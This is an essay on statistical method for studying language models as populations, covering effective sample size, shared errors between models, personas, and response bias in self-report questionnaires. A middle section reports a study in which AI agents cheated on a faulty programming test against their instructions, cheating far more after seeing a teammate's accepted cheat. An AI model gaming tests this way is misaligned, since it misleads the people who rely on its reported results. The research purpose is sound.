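A model can choose consistently between outcomes without behaving in line with those preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices between pairs of religions, animals, countries or policies. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-back choices, but the study still found a gap between the models' preferences and their behavior. The held-back choices were more questions of the same kind, so they tested whether a model's answers were consistent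 with one another, not whether it would work harder for an outcome it had ranked highly.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested preferences in games where choices affected a model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The researchers used each model's answers to separate questions to estimate how much it valued these outcomes, then used the estimates to predict its choices in the games. They looked only at the final round, where a model has no later moves to plan for. The estimates and the choices differed most consistently in how much weight the model gave its own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the effect of the mismatch depended on the game and the model, so a model's answers could predict its choices well in one game and poorly in another.

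## What counts as a population of models?

A population is the wider set of cases that a conclusion is about, and a sample is the part of it that researchers measure. Kraus's correlation of .38 comes from samples of people, and each person is clearly a separate case. With language models, researchers have to decide what counts as a case. They can collect models from different companies, train the same model several times, or give one model a thousand personas. Each method produces a correlation, but the correlations describe different populations.

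Three questions help to judge whether a set of cases suits a study. What wider set should the conclusion cover? Are the cases interchangeable for that purpose, so that it doesn't matter which ones the researcher picked? Do they vary independently, or does knowing one case's score help predict another's?

| Possible cases | Wider set | Interchangeable? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Current models, and perhaps future ones | Roughly, though size, date and purpose differ | No, many share data or ancestors |
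| Developer families | Companies' ways of building models | Hardly, since there are few and they differ greatly | More than single models, but they still share data |
| Checkpoints, or saved states of a model in training | Stages of one training run | No, their order matters | No, each develops from the one before |
| Training runs with different seeds | Models that one recipe could produce | Yes | Yes, for a given recipe |
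| Fine-tuned variants | Ways of adapting one base model | Only if the adaptations are comparable | No, they inherit the same weights |
| Perturbed copies | Slightly altered versions of one network | Yes, by design | Only in their alterations |
| Personas | Characters that one model can play | Yes, if drawn at random from a defined list | Only in their descriptions |
| Repeated runs | One model's responses to one prompt | Yes | Yes, in separate sessions |
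| Deployed instances, weighted by use | Conversations that users have | No, popular models count for more | No, millions may share one model |

In a training run, the seed sets the model's random initial weights, not the random draws of tokens. An instance is a copy of a model that serves users.

### Units and the fixed-effect fallacy

Lin distinguishes the unit of analysis from the unit of observation, which is one response to one item in one session, and from the experimental unit, which is the smallest entity that researchers sample or manipulate independently. If a researcher asks six models the same question 20 times each and averages each model's answers, she has 120 observations but only six cases for comparing models.

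The experimental unit is the model when researchers compare models, the prompt when they compare prompts within one model, and the session when they test how repeatable the answers are. Lin likens a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a participant who reads 40 sentences in an experiment and still counts as one person. Counting a model's responses as independent subjects is pseudoreplication, and Lin warns that ignoring such dependence can make the uncertainty look three or more times smaller than it is.

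A related mistake concerns the questions. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and the psychologist Herbert Clark took up in 1973. Suppose that people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter happens to draw a list with easy nouns and hard verbs, another draws the reverse, and each gives their list to many participants. Both find a statistically significant difference, in opposite directions, and each concludes that it holds for nouns and verbs in general. More participants would not help, because the words would still be the same. The experimenters analyze their words as if no others mattered but draw a conclusion about all words, which Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

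Ball and colleagues showed how easily this happens with GPT-4, an older model. They asked it how many times "mango" appeared in a list of 20 items, each either "mango" or "peach". Over 500 random lists, it was right 48.2 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 4 points. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76.2 percent. When they kept the original order but replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy was 29.6 percent. The margin of error accounted for variation among random lists of mangoes and peaches, but not for changes to the order of the prompt or the words being counted.

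A researcher can wrongly generalize to other questions after giving one honesty questionnaire to 50 models, or to other models after giving thousands of questions to only six.

### How many independent cases are 20,000 runs?

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often language models admit their errors, on average across models. She collects N runs in total, m from each of k models. Part of the variation in single runs lies between models, and this part is the variance share, or intraclass correlation (ICC). Messing's formula for averaging over wordings works for models too. If σ² is the variance of a single run, then:

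variance of the average = σ² × [ICC / k + (1 − ICC) / N]

With independent cases, the variance of the average would be σ² divided by their number. The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of independent cases that would give the same variance as the runs in hand. Since k = N / m, it works out as:

n_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

This formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish (1965). For 20,000 runs spread evenly over six models, m is about 3,333. With an ICC of .10, the denominator is about 334, so n_eff is about 60.

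| ICC | n_eff with 6 models | n_eff with 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| .01 | 583 | 1,133 |
| .10 | 60 | 119 |
| .50 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 |

Both columns use 20,000 runs. Collecting another 20,000 from the same six models would leave the n_eff of 60 almost unchanged, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having so few models. As the ICC approaches 1, runs from the same model give increasingly similar scores, and n_eff approaches 6.

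An n_eff of 60 means that the researcher's average is as precise as one from 60 runs, each from a different, randomly chosen model. It doesn't mean that she has 60 models. The formula applies only to averages. If she correlates the models' average self-reports with their average behavior, she has six points however many runs she collects, and more runs only make each point more accurate. A correlation across six points has to exceed about .81 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

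Lin suggests using at least about 20 models for statistical methods that estimate how much models vary. With fewer than five, Lin recommends describing the tested models without generalizing to other models, and generalizing to other questions only if the researcher sampled the questions from a defined set.

### Comparing conditions within each model

The calculation changes if every model receives both treatments. Suppose three models admit errors in 20, 50 and 80 percent of runs, and a warning raises each figure by 10 points. The models differ greatly, so the ICC is high and their average is hard to generalize. But the warning has the same effect on all three, and subtracting each model's rate without the warning from its rate with the warning removes the differences in their usual levels.

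With equal numbers of runs in the two conditions, the variance of the average effect is:

T / k + 4W / N

Here T is the variance of the true effect across models, and W is the variance among runs of the same model in the same condition. If the conclusion is only about the tested models, T doesn't add uncertainty, and 20,000 runs can estimate the effect very precisely. If the conclusion is about models in general, T / k adds uncertainty, and the researcher again has only k models.

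Random assignment matters less here than with people, because new sessions with one fixed model have no prior history that could make them differ. Servers and software can still change during a study, but running the conditions in random order helps keep those changes from biasing the comparison.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that can use tools. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code only to pass the test. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by forcing its code to pass. Vaid varied what agents could see of their teammates' work, including whether an automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat.

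The main comparisons were within models. Most experiments had 84 agents in each condition, six on each of 14 problems, and the analysis compared conditions within each problem. When Vaid added one accepted cheat to the record of teammates' work, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent for the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Each result is strong evidence about the effect on that model when it works on such problems, even though 20,000 runs on six models can be equivalent to only 60 independent cases.

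The 20,111 figure is still a poor guide to how widely the results apply. Vaid counts an agent again in every round, and ran about 16,000 of the agents on gpt-5.6-luna. Of the other five models, four are also from OpenAI and one is from Anthropic. If we pooled all the agents to estimate an average cheating rate across models, gpt-5.6-luna would dominate the estimate. With an ICC of .10 and the remaining agents spread evenly over the other models, n_eff would be about 15 instead of 60.

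Nearly half of the agents, 9,167, worked in 12 networks where each could see its neighbors' code. Because agents in the same network could influence one another, a comparison between types of network has a sample size of 12 networks. Cheating reached 34 percent in networks with random links and 26 percent in clustered ones, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

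The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid's meta-analysis found that an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 63, but its plan excluded comparisons in which nobody cheated in either condition. This excluded Claude, so the estimate describes models that cheat at least sometimes. The experiments establish that cheating can spread among agents running on several OpenAI models, and Vaid also found the effect in two small open models, but these results do not show how common it is among models in general. One Anthropic model also cannot represent all of the developer's models. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

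### Shared data and shared mistakes

Kish's formula accounts for similarity between runs of the same model, but it treats the models themselves as independent. Many are not, because developers train them on much of the same web text, train some on other models' outputs (distillation), and build new models from existing ones.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent. Random guessing is a low baseline, because even unrelated test-takers would tend to pick the more tempting wrong answers.

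The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the larger leaderboard, with other factors held constant, models agreed about 7 points more if they shared a company and about 8 points more if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time. Counting companies can therefore overstate how many separate cases a study has.

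*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts shared errors into an effective number of models. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the average correlation between two models' errors was .39. Kish's formula also works here if we treat the nine models as one group of correlated cases, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × .391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Human annotators were not independent either, but they provided 5.8 effective votes on the same task.

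An effective number depends on what we want to estimate. Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran a panel of 32 models on three tasks of this type in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* The panel was worth about two votes when they counted only whether each model was right or wrong, and 2.3 to 3.8 human annotators when they measured how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion. On a measure of how varied the models' errors were, it was worth 4.2 to 6.5.

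The effective number also depends on which models are in the sample and on the task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated .53 within a model family and .34 between families, so a model from a new family added more information than another prompt. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation between 13 judges' scores was .49 on two datasets and .71 on a third.

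Correlations between forecasting errors are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of .74 to .82 between the errors of three developers' models on 568 questions about events, and suggests shared training data as one cause. But each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. If an unlikely event occurs, sensible forecasters who have nothing else in common will all be wrong in the same direction. A correlation of .80 would be better evidence of shared training data if unrelated human forecasters had a much lower one.

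All these correlations are across questions, so they are not estimates of the ICC in a study of honesty. Two models can miss the same exam questions and still differ in how often they admit mistakes. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the model-specific share at about .04 in one set of tests and .97 in another, so researchers need to estimate dependence for the behavior they are studying.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

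Open-ended writing gives models more room to differ than an exam does. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above .8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from .71 to .82.

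These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between .1 and .2, but they describe this only as a reference for the scale, since most such pairs answer different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above .8, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. The original pairs scored above .8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human responses to the same requests, so we don't know whether people's responses would have been more varied.

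The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of responses in their plot, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found many smaller groups, but 80.5 percent of the responses still included a river. Of the 12 topics they compared, time was among those with the least varied responses.

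If different models write almost the same things, little of the variation lies between models, so the ICC is low and Kish's formula gives a large effective sample size (n_eff). That is right for an average across today's models, which can be estimated well from a few of them. But if they all write about rivers because they learned from the same data, testing more of them won't tell us what a model with different training would write. The ICC doesn't reflect this shared influence because it affects every model in the sample.

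### Tracing models to a common ancestor

Researchers who can inspect models' weights can test directly for some shared origins. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began training from separately drawn random weights. One of its tests relies on the fact that the order of a network's hidden units, its internal computing elements, is arbitrary, so the same training could equally well have produced a copy with those units shuffled. If the original model resembles a second model much more closely than its shuffled copies do, the two models probably have a common starting point.

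They tested 21 models with the same architecture, 12 of which were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One model was still recognizable as a descendant of Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training. Because the 12 variants started from the same weights, the 21 models had at most ten separate starting points.

This sense of independence is too narrow for a study of attitudes and behavior. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs, and such models could behave very similarly. But two fine-tuned variants with a common ancestor could behave differently if their developers trained them for different purposes. The test identifies shared weights, so researchers still have to measure how much the models' behavior overlaps.

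Linguists face a similar problem because related languages inherit features from the same ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes how linguists have adapted methods from biology that use a family tree to account for common descent. Researchers could do the same for models instead of grouping them by company. But developers of closed models don't release the weights that Zhu's tests require, and a tree would miss distillation between branches, much as a tree of languages can miss borrowed words.

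Running the same training recipe several times from different starting weights produces models whose ancestry is known. A researcher could then ask how often that recipe produces a model whose behavior matches its self-reports. The runs would be interchangeable, and independent apart from what the recipe fixes, but the answer would apply only to that recipe. Checkpoints from a single run take less compute and can show when self-reports begin to match behavior during training, but they are all stages of one model's development, so 50 checkpoints can't be counted as 50 models.

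### Populations made from one model

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) argued in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* that a single model, like a single human participant, might be an outlier. Their tool, PopulationLM, makes copies of one network and switches off a random selection of units in each, a technique called dropout. It saves each selection so that researchers can use the same copy in several tests. They recommend 50 copies with about 10 percent of units off. They rejected mixed groups of different models because they wanted to study one kind of model at a time, and separately trained copies because training costs too much.

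Roberts and colleagues tried this on nine small, older models with 66 to 355 million parameters. In one experiment, they tested whether a model gives the category "bird" a higher probability after a typical member, such as a sparrow, than after an unusual one. The altered copies showed this pattern, but more weakly than the unaltered models. In another, they tested whether models favor a sentence structure they have just encountered, and found little sign that they do. They concluded that single models tend to exaggerate human-like effects.

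The experiment on sentence structure only weakly supports that conclusion, because Roberts and colleagues also added a better control. In the models that seemed to show the effect, an earlier sentence with the same meaning but a different structure raised the probability almost as much. Testing a single unaltered model could have revealed the same problem. The copies are most useful for testing whether a result survives small changes to the network. Roberts and colleagues don't claim that the copies resemble a group of people, and in most of the models, the copies' results differed detectably from the original's.

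Personas offer a larger and cheaper population. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) used a model to simulate many participants and reproduced several human experiments. It failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many people's guesses is often accurate because their errors cancel. The people simulated by larger and more aligned models gave implausibly accurate answers. Lin attributes the failure to a lack of independent errors, which is unsurprising when one model writes every answer.

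*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (Milička, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for treating personas as the subjects. On this view, the model is only a substrate, and the objects of study are the characters it simulates. A claim that language models can do something means "we have found an entity based on this model that can" do it. The ordinary assistant is one of these characters, so researchers who leave out the persona are studying the character that users usually meet rather than the model itself.

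Even if Milička is right, a researcher has to say which characters the conclusion covers. Fifty personas written for a study are not a random sample of everything the model could play. The researcher can also create as many personas or perturbed copies as she likes. With 10,000 of either, a correlation of .02, as small as the one Corey found between attitudes and cheating, would be statistically significant. Significance would show only that the correlation in this artificial population is probably not exactly zero.

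Repeated runs are a sample of what one model would do under one condition. Researchers can use them to measure how often the model admits its errors, but not to calculate a meaningful correlation between separate sessions.

### Counting conversations instead of models

A regulator may care more about what happens to users than about models. Suppose one model handles 80 percent of conversations and admits its errors 60 percent of the time, while two others handle 15 and 5 percent and admit theirs 90 percent of the time. The average across models is 80 percent, but the average across conversations is 66 percent. A correlation that gives each model equal weight would describe differences between products rather than what a typical user experiences.

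To describe users' experience, the researcher also needs realistic prompts. Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations but weighted all 25 models equally, so their results describe how similar the models are rather than how similar the text that people read is. Usage data would supply the weights, but even millions of conversations with one model would be poor evidence about its successor.

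### Do models need sampling theory at all?

Researchers who compare models usually treat them as individuals with measurable differences. Kim and colleagues could relate models' shared errors to company, architecture and accuracy because these vary across models. A between-model correlation requires this approach, which works best with many models from separate lineages. Its weakness is that nobody has a random sample of possible models. Companies decide which ones to build and release, and researchers test those they can afford or access.

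A researcher can arguably treat the models she tests as the whole population instead of a sample. If only eight models meet a hospital's requirements and she tests all eight, the correlation across them describes the available choices. She doesn't need a significance test to generalize to other models, because she draws no conclusions about them. Lin's advice to treat results from a few models as descriptive is close to this view. The researcher still has to allow for error from the particular prompts and runs, and the list of models soon becomes outdated. By the time Kohli published results for nine judges in 2026, OpenAI had released successors to one of them, GPT-4o.

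In Milička's view, neither list contains the right subjects, because the characters are the ones who speak and act. A researcher who wants to know whether one model can play honest and dishonest people convincingly should sample characters, and adding more companies' models would not help.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. Suppose three studies each report a correlation of .50 between self-reported and actual honesty. One used 40 models from different developers, one used all eight models available to a hospital, and one used 500 personas on a single model. The first gives some evidence about whether a new model's self-report will help rank it against others. The second helps the hospital choose among the eight. The third indicates that this model tends to act more honestly when it plays a character who claims to be more honest.

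Separating the questions still leaves the problem of generalizing beyond what was tested. If the hospital's researcher wants to apply her result to next year's models, she needs a reason to expect them to resemble this year's. The researcher with 500 personas has to test the ordinary assistant too if she wants to draw conclusions about it.

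## Do models that report more of a tendency show more of it?

To repeat the typical human study with language models, a researcher has to treat each model as one participant. She gives many models the same questionnaire, averages each model's answers and its measured behavior, and correlates the two averages across models. This between-model correlation is the closest counterpart to Kraus's .38. Kocielnik and colleagues estimated between-model slopes, which describe the same kind of relation, but across only 11 models.

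### Twenty-five models describe themselves

Contreras (2026) designed a larger study for this comparison, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier researchers had mostly given models human personality tests. When the scores failed to predict behavior, it could have been because models' self-reports are uninformative or because human trait words don't fit the ways models differ. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. One item reads, "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

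Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. In 240 of the items, the model rated its agreement on a five-point scale, and in the other 60 it chose among responses to a scenario. Contreras then applied factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, to the 240 agreement items. It sorted 100 of them into five tendencies:

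- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with what they say.
- **Deference:** keeping to the request and withholding judgment.
- **Guardedness:** refusing unclear requests or treating them with caution.
- **Boldness:** giving original, confident and opinionated answers.
- **Verbosity:** adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

Contreras measured behavior with 20 ordinary user requests, four for each tendency. Each of the 25 models answered every request five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on all five tendencies, which gave a median of 37 ratings per model. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all the responses except those from its own developer's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the main result.

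| Tendency | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | First column after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 (−.33 to .47) | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .53 | .31 | .71 |
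| **Average** | .09 (−.07 to .18) | .51 | | |

Models that reported more of a tendency hardly showed more of it on average. The human and model judges agreed with each other much better (.51), so the models did behave in visibly different ways. But .51 is not a fair target for self-reports, because both groups of judges read responses to the same 20 requests, whereas the models answered the questionnaire without seeing any of them.

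Guardedness is the most informative case, because the judges agreed about it more than about any other tendency, and the models' self-reports still didn't match the judges' ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above the average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Self-reported verbosity correlated .35 with how often a model offered to do more, but only .12 with the number of words in its responses. Most of the verbosity items are about additions such as these offers, so the models do not seem to have been reporting length.

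The human ratings cover all 20 requests, including many that gave a model little reason to be cautious, such as a request for restaurant recommendations. When Contreras used only the four requests meant to bring out each tendency, the correlation for guardedness rose from −.14 to .35, while the one for responsiveness fell from .18 to −.42. Four requests are too few to rely on, the responsiveness ratings on them had a reliability of about zero, and Contreras treats both results as hypotheses. Models' reports about their caution may still hold for risky requests but not for harmless ones.

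If only models had judged responsiveness, its correlation with self-reports would have been .53 instead of .18. Perhaps training has given the self-reporting models and the model judges a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The evidence for a real difference is weak (p = .04 in one of five possible comparisons), but controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the higher correlation.

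### Correcting for noisy ratings

A few dozen ratings give only a rough measure of how guarded or verbose a model is. Contreras corrected for this measurement error with the classical formula, dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities of the two measures.

To estimate how reliable the human ratings were, Contreras split each model's ratings into two random halves, correlated the two sets of 25 averages, and adjusted the correlation because half the ratings are less reliable than all of them. For the self-reports, Contreras correlated the scores from the first 15 runs with those from the last 15. This correlation was at least .965 for every tendency.

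For verbosity, the two reliabilities are .31 and .99, so even a perfect self-report would correlate only about .56 (the square root of their product) with these ratings. The observed correlation of .40 is 71 percent of that ceiling. For guardedness, the ceiling is .78, and correcting for it only changes the correlation from −.14 to −.18, so noisy ratings can't explain why the self-reports on guardedness failed.

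Dividing by the ceiling magnifies the correlation and its chance error by the same factor, so the .71 is no more certain than the .40 it came from. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval for verbosity by .56 gives a range from −.32 to 1.25, though a correlation can't exceed 1.

The correction also treats the self-reports as almost perfectly reliable, but they are reliable only in that a model repeats its answers to the same items. Contreras had written both agreement items and scenario items for 12 candidate tendencies, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −.07). A model's rank therefore depended on the item format, and the figure of .965 doesn't include that source of error.

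### What 25 models can rule out

With 25 independent cases, a correlation has to exceed about .40 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true correlation of .40. The small sample also makes the intervals for single tendencies wide. Kraus's .38 falls outside the intervals for deference and guardedness but inside the other three, so the study doesn't establish whether models' reports about boldness, for example, are as informative as people's attitudes usually are.

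The interval for the average is narrower because chance errors in the five correlations partly cancel. Its upper end, .18, is well below Kraus's figure, and dividing by the average ceiling of about .65 raises it only to about .28. The study is therefore good evidence against a moderate correlation across these tendencies in general, though one or two of the tendencies could still have a real correlation. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because several models share a developer, but leaving out any one developer did not change the conclusions.

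Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared 25 models and found that self-reported values poorly predicted the advice the models gave. However, their scenarios left less variation in advice to predict. Even when human annotators were evenly divided between two actions, at least 83 percent of the responses from ten model families favored the same action.

### Do the scores differ because of the trait?

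Models can differ reliably in their questionnaire scores without differing in the trait the questionnaire is supposed to measure. If agreement always counts toward the trait, a respondent who tends to agree with everything gets a high score. To detect this bias, psychologists mix forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one.

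Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this contrast to estimate how much of the difference between models is bias. They write the answer of respondent i to item j as:

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + e_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait, b_i is the respondent's bias and e_ij is error. The key k_j is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Averaging over many items removes most of the error, which leaves a forward mean F and a reverse mean R for each respondent:

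F_i = θ_i + b_i

R_i = 2m − θ_i + b_i

A stronger trait raises F and lowers R, while a stronger bias raises both. The covariance of F and R is the average product of their distances from their own averages. The constant 2m has no effect on it. The terms that combine trait and bias appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the result is:

Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

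A positive covariance therefore means that respondents differ more in bias than in the trait. If trait and bias are unrelated, F and R each have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b), and their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by that sum. Rearranging gives the share of the variation that is due to bias:

bias share = Var(b) / [Var(θ) + Var(b)] = (1 + ρ) / 2

An example with four invented models shows what this does to an attitude-behavior correlation. The models answer a questionnaire about caution on a scale from 1 to 5, then do a task in which they can act cautiously or not. The trait is the scale's midpoint, 3, plus half the difference between the two means. The bias is the average of the two means minus 3.

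| Model | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias | Cautious actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 20% |
| B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | −1.2 | 40% |
| C | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 60% |
| D | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 80% |

The correlation between the forward and reverse means is .60, so the bias share is .80. The trait scores correlate perfectly with behavior, but a researcher who used only forward items would find a correlation of .45. In general, if bias is unrelated to behavior:

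r with forward items only = r with the trait × √(1 − bias share)

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models (46 open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten proprietary) and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. Depending on the trait, the correlation between mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items ranged from −.82 to −.69 across people and from .61 to .81 across models. Response bias therefore accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models.

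The bias share for neuroticism was 84 percent across models and 9 percent across people. At those levels, a questionnaire with only forward items would reduce a true correlation of .50 with behavior to .20 in models, but only to .48 in people. An attitude scale that works well in human studies could therefore fail across models even if the trait guided their behavior just as much.

Five models were so biased that they gave the same number for every item, but excluding them still left correlations of .55 to .74. The result also hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped reverse items that contained a negation, so misread negations don't explain it either. Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so the bias wasn't simply a tendency to agree.

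Among the open-weight models, larger ones were not significantly less biased. The proprietary models were less biased, but their forward and reverse means were still positively correlated. There were only ten proprietary models, so the figure of 81 to 90 percent mainly describes open-weight models, many of them small. The share among leading commercial models may be lower.

Meyer and colleagues also tested whether bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks about personality and risk, they compared the proportion of reverse items with the average correlation between items after reversing the scores of those items. For the models, a higher proportion of reverse items went with less agreement between items (r = −.95, compared with −.41 for people). When almost all items ran in the same direction, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well items agree,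 was between .85 and .96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, where the bias cancels out, the average correlation between items was close to zero.

Response bias also affected the behavioral tasks among the 29 instruments. If option B is always the riskier gamble, for example, a model that favors the letter B looks like a risk-taker. Response bias can therefore distort both the self-reports and the behavioral measures in an attitude-behavior correlation.

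Contreras's scales are highly internally consistent, with alphas of at least .93, but this doesn't rule out bias. Contreras wrote about half of the agreement items in reverse but advises treating the final boldness and verbosity scales as forward-only. Any bias unrelated to what human raters see in a model's responses will have weakened the verbosity correlation, so the true figure may be higher than .40. Contreras also found that an earlier version of the analysis had mistakenly averaged items that ran in opposite directions. For guardedness, the resulting score correlated −.42 with the correct one, and fixing it removed a positive correlation with behavior.

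Meyer and colleagues did not test whether removing the bias makes self-reports better predictors of behavior. Their results give little reason to expect that it would. When balanced instruments canceled the bias, responses to the items were barely consistent with one another, so there was little evidence of a trait that could predict behavior.

### Judgments that belong to one model

None of this means that models are interchangeable. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is. Each model rated each word five times, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. The researchers split every rating into five parts:

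rating = overall average + word + model + model-by-word + chance

The word part is what the models agree on, and it accounted for 32.1 percent of the variation on average. The model part is each model's response bias. The model-by-word part is how one model judges a particular word after allowing for the other two parts. It accounted for 16.9 percent on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 percent for how masculine or feminine it is. In simulated data without these model-specific judgments, the same calculation gave less than 0.04 percent.

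These judgments are also related across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's unusual ratings on one scale from unusual ratings on the other 13. A model's own ratings explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much as other models' ratings did.

Some of the 16.9 percent could still be a matter of style. The equation removes a model's tendency to rate everything higher but not a tendency to use the ends of the scale. A model that uses the ends more will rate exciting words higher and dull words lower than other models do, and the equation counts this as judgment about the words.

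The 16.9 percent is compatible with the 81 to 90 percent that Meyer and colleagues found, because the two percentages are shares of different totals. Meyer and colleagues divided up the variation in average scores between models, while Kriegmair and Wulff divided up the variation in single ratings, which includes chance and differences between words. If a model rates "thunder" as more exciting than other models do and "wedding" as less exciting, the two deviations cancel in its average, but a bias toward high numbers remains. A questionnaire score is such an average, so it can lose much of what is distinctive about a model and keep the bias. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the distinctive judgments predict what a model does.

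### Risk attitudes and recognizable answers

Self-reports could also fail because models have no stable tendencies to report. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) looked for such a tendency in behavior in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through hidden winds, decided how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how boldly they acted for a given rating.

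The six models had the same order of boldness in the medical and investment tasks. The order in the drone task had a rank correlation of only .33 with the other two, because Grok 4 was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the others. Without Grok 4, the order was identical in all three tasks. This match probably isn't just a result of choosing which model to exclude after seeing the results. If the drone order had been random, there would have been only about a 4 percent chance of getting a match by excluding one model.

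A larger problem is that boldness depends on the danger ratings. If two models make the same decisions but one habitually gives higher danger ratings, that model will look bolder because it appears to accept more danger. This response bias could carry over from task to task and keep the order of the models stable. The study is suggestive evidence that models differ in their attitudes to risk, but the evidence would be stronger if the order also held for decisions in identical situations, without the ratings.

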